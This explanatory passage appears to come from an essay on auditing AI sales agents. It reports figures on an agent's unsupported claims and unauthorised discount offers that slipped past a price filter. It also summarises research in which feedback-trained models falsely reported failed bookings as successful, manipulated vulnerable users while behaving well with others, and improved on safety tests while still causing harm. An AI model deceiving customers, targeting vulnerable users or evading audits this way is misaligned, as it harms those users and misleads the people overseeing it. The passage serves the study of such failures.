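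| Complaints per 1,000 visitors | 0.18 | 0.20 (no agent) |

Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (95% interval 5.1% to 14.9%). If the figures are right, a sales agent can earn its sponsor a good deal of money while rarely making things up. They also suggest that training can reduce unsupported claims beyond what instructions and filters achieve, since the GPT-5.2 agent had both and made nearly four times as many such claims per turn as Javo. But the two agents were built on different models, which may account for part of the gap.

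A low rate can still add up to many false claims. About 452,000 visitors talked to Javo, and the typical conversation had eight messages. If half of these were Javo's, a rate of 0.15% means roughly 2,700 unsupported claims in five months.

The complaint rate is a weak test of honesty. Only 8% of the visitors offered Javo talked to it, so the other 92% dilute any effect on complaints. A customer also has to discover a false claim before complaining about it. Tannenbaum planned to pause an agent on any site where complaints exceeded three times their earlier level, so complaints could triple without triggering a pause. The actual pauses, on two sites for a total of five site-days, followed unauthorised discount offers. The price filter was meant to prevent such offers but evidently let some through.

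Tests with simulated customers give a rough idea of how much the constraint training reduced performance. The sales score runs from 0 to 10, and the policy score is the share of retail tasks that the model completed within a store's rules.

| Version of the model | Sales score | Policy score |
|---|---|---|
| Before sales training | 5.73 | 65% |
| Trained to imitate sellers | 6.51 | 70% |
| Also trained to prefer replies that led towards a sale, without constraint examples | 7.13 | 58% |
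| Full training, with constraint examples | 7.01 | 73% |

Leaving out the constraint examples raised the sales score by 0.12 and lowered the policy score by 15 points. El and Zou observed the same trade-off, but here the constraints reduced the sales score very little. No customers saw the version without constraint examples, so its rate of false claims on a real website is unknown.

The auditors' rubric also included pressure after a refusal, such as a third offer to someone who had said "no thanks, just browsing", but the results don't show how often this happened. They also don't show how often the human sales staff made unsupported claims, although the auditors read 1,000 of the staff's conversations. A shop therefore can't use the study to judge whether replacing its staff would make its sales chat more or less honest.

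### What a random audit misses

Random audits work best when a problem is spread evenly across recipients. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on approval from simulated users. A booking assistant learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded, since the user couldn't see the error. In therapy-style chats, a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

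Williams and colleagues used another model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation, possibly because the filter had missed the subtler examples. Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the harm only a little, yet it improved the model's results on standard safety tests. A company relying on those tests could have been reassured while its product was still manipulating its most vulnerable users.

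If 2% of the clinic's patients were vulnerable, an auditor who read 100 random conversations would find two with vulnerable patients on average, and none 13% of the time. The auditor would learn far more about how the model treats recently bereaved patients by reading 100 of their conversations. To choose that sample, the auditor needs the record of deaths, which the clinic should keep from the model that writes the messages.
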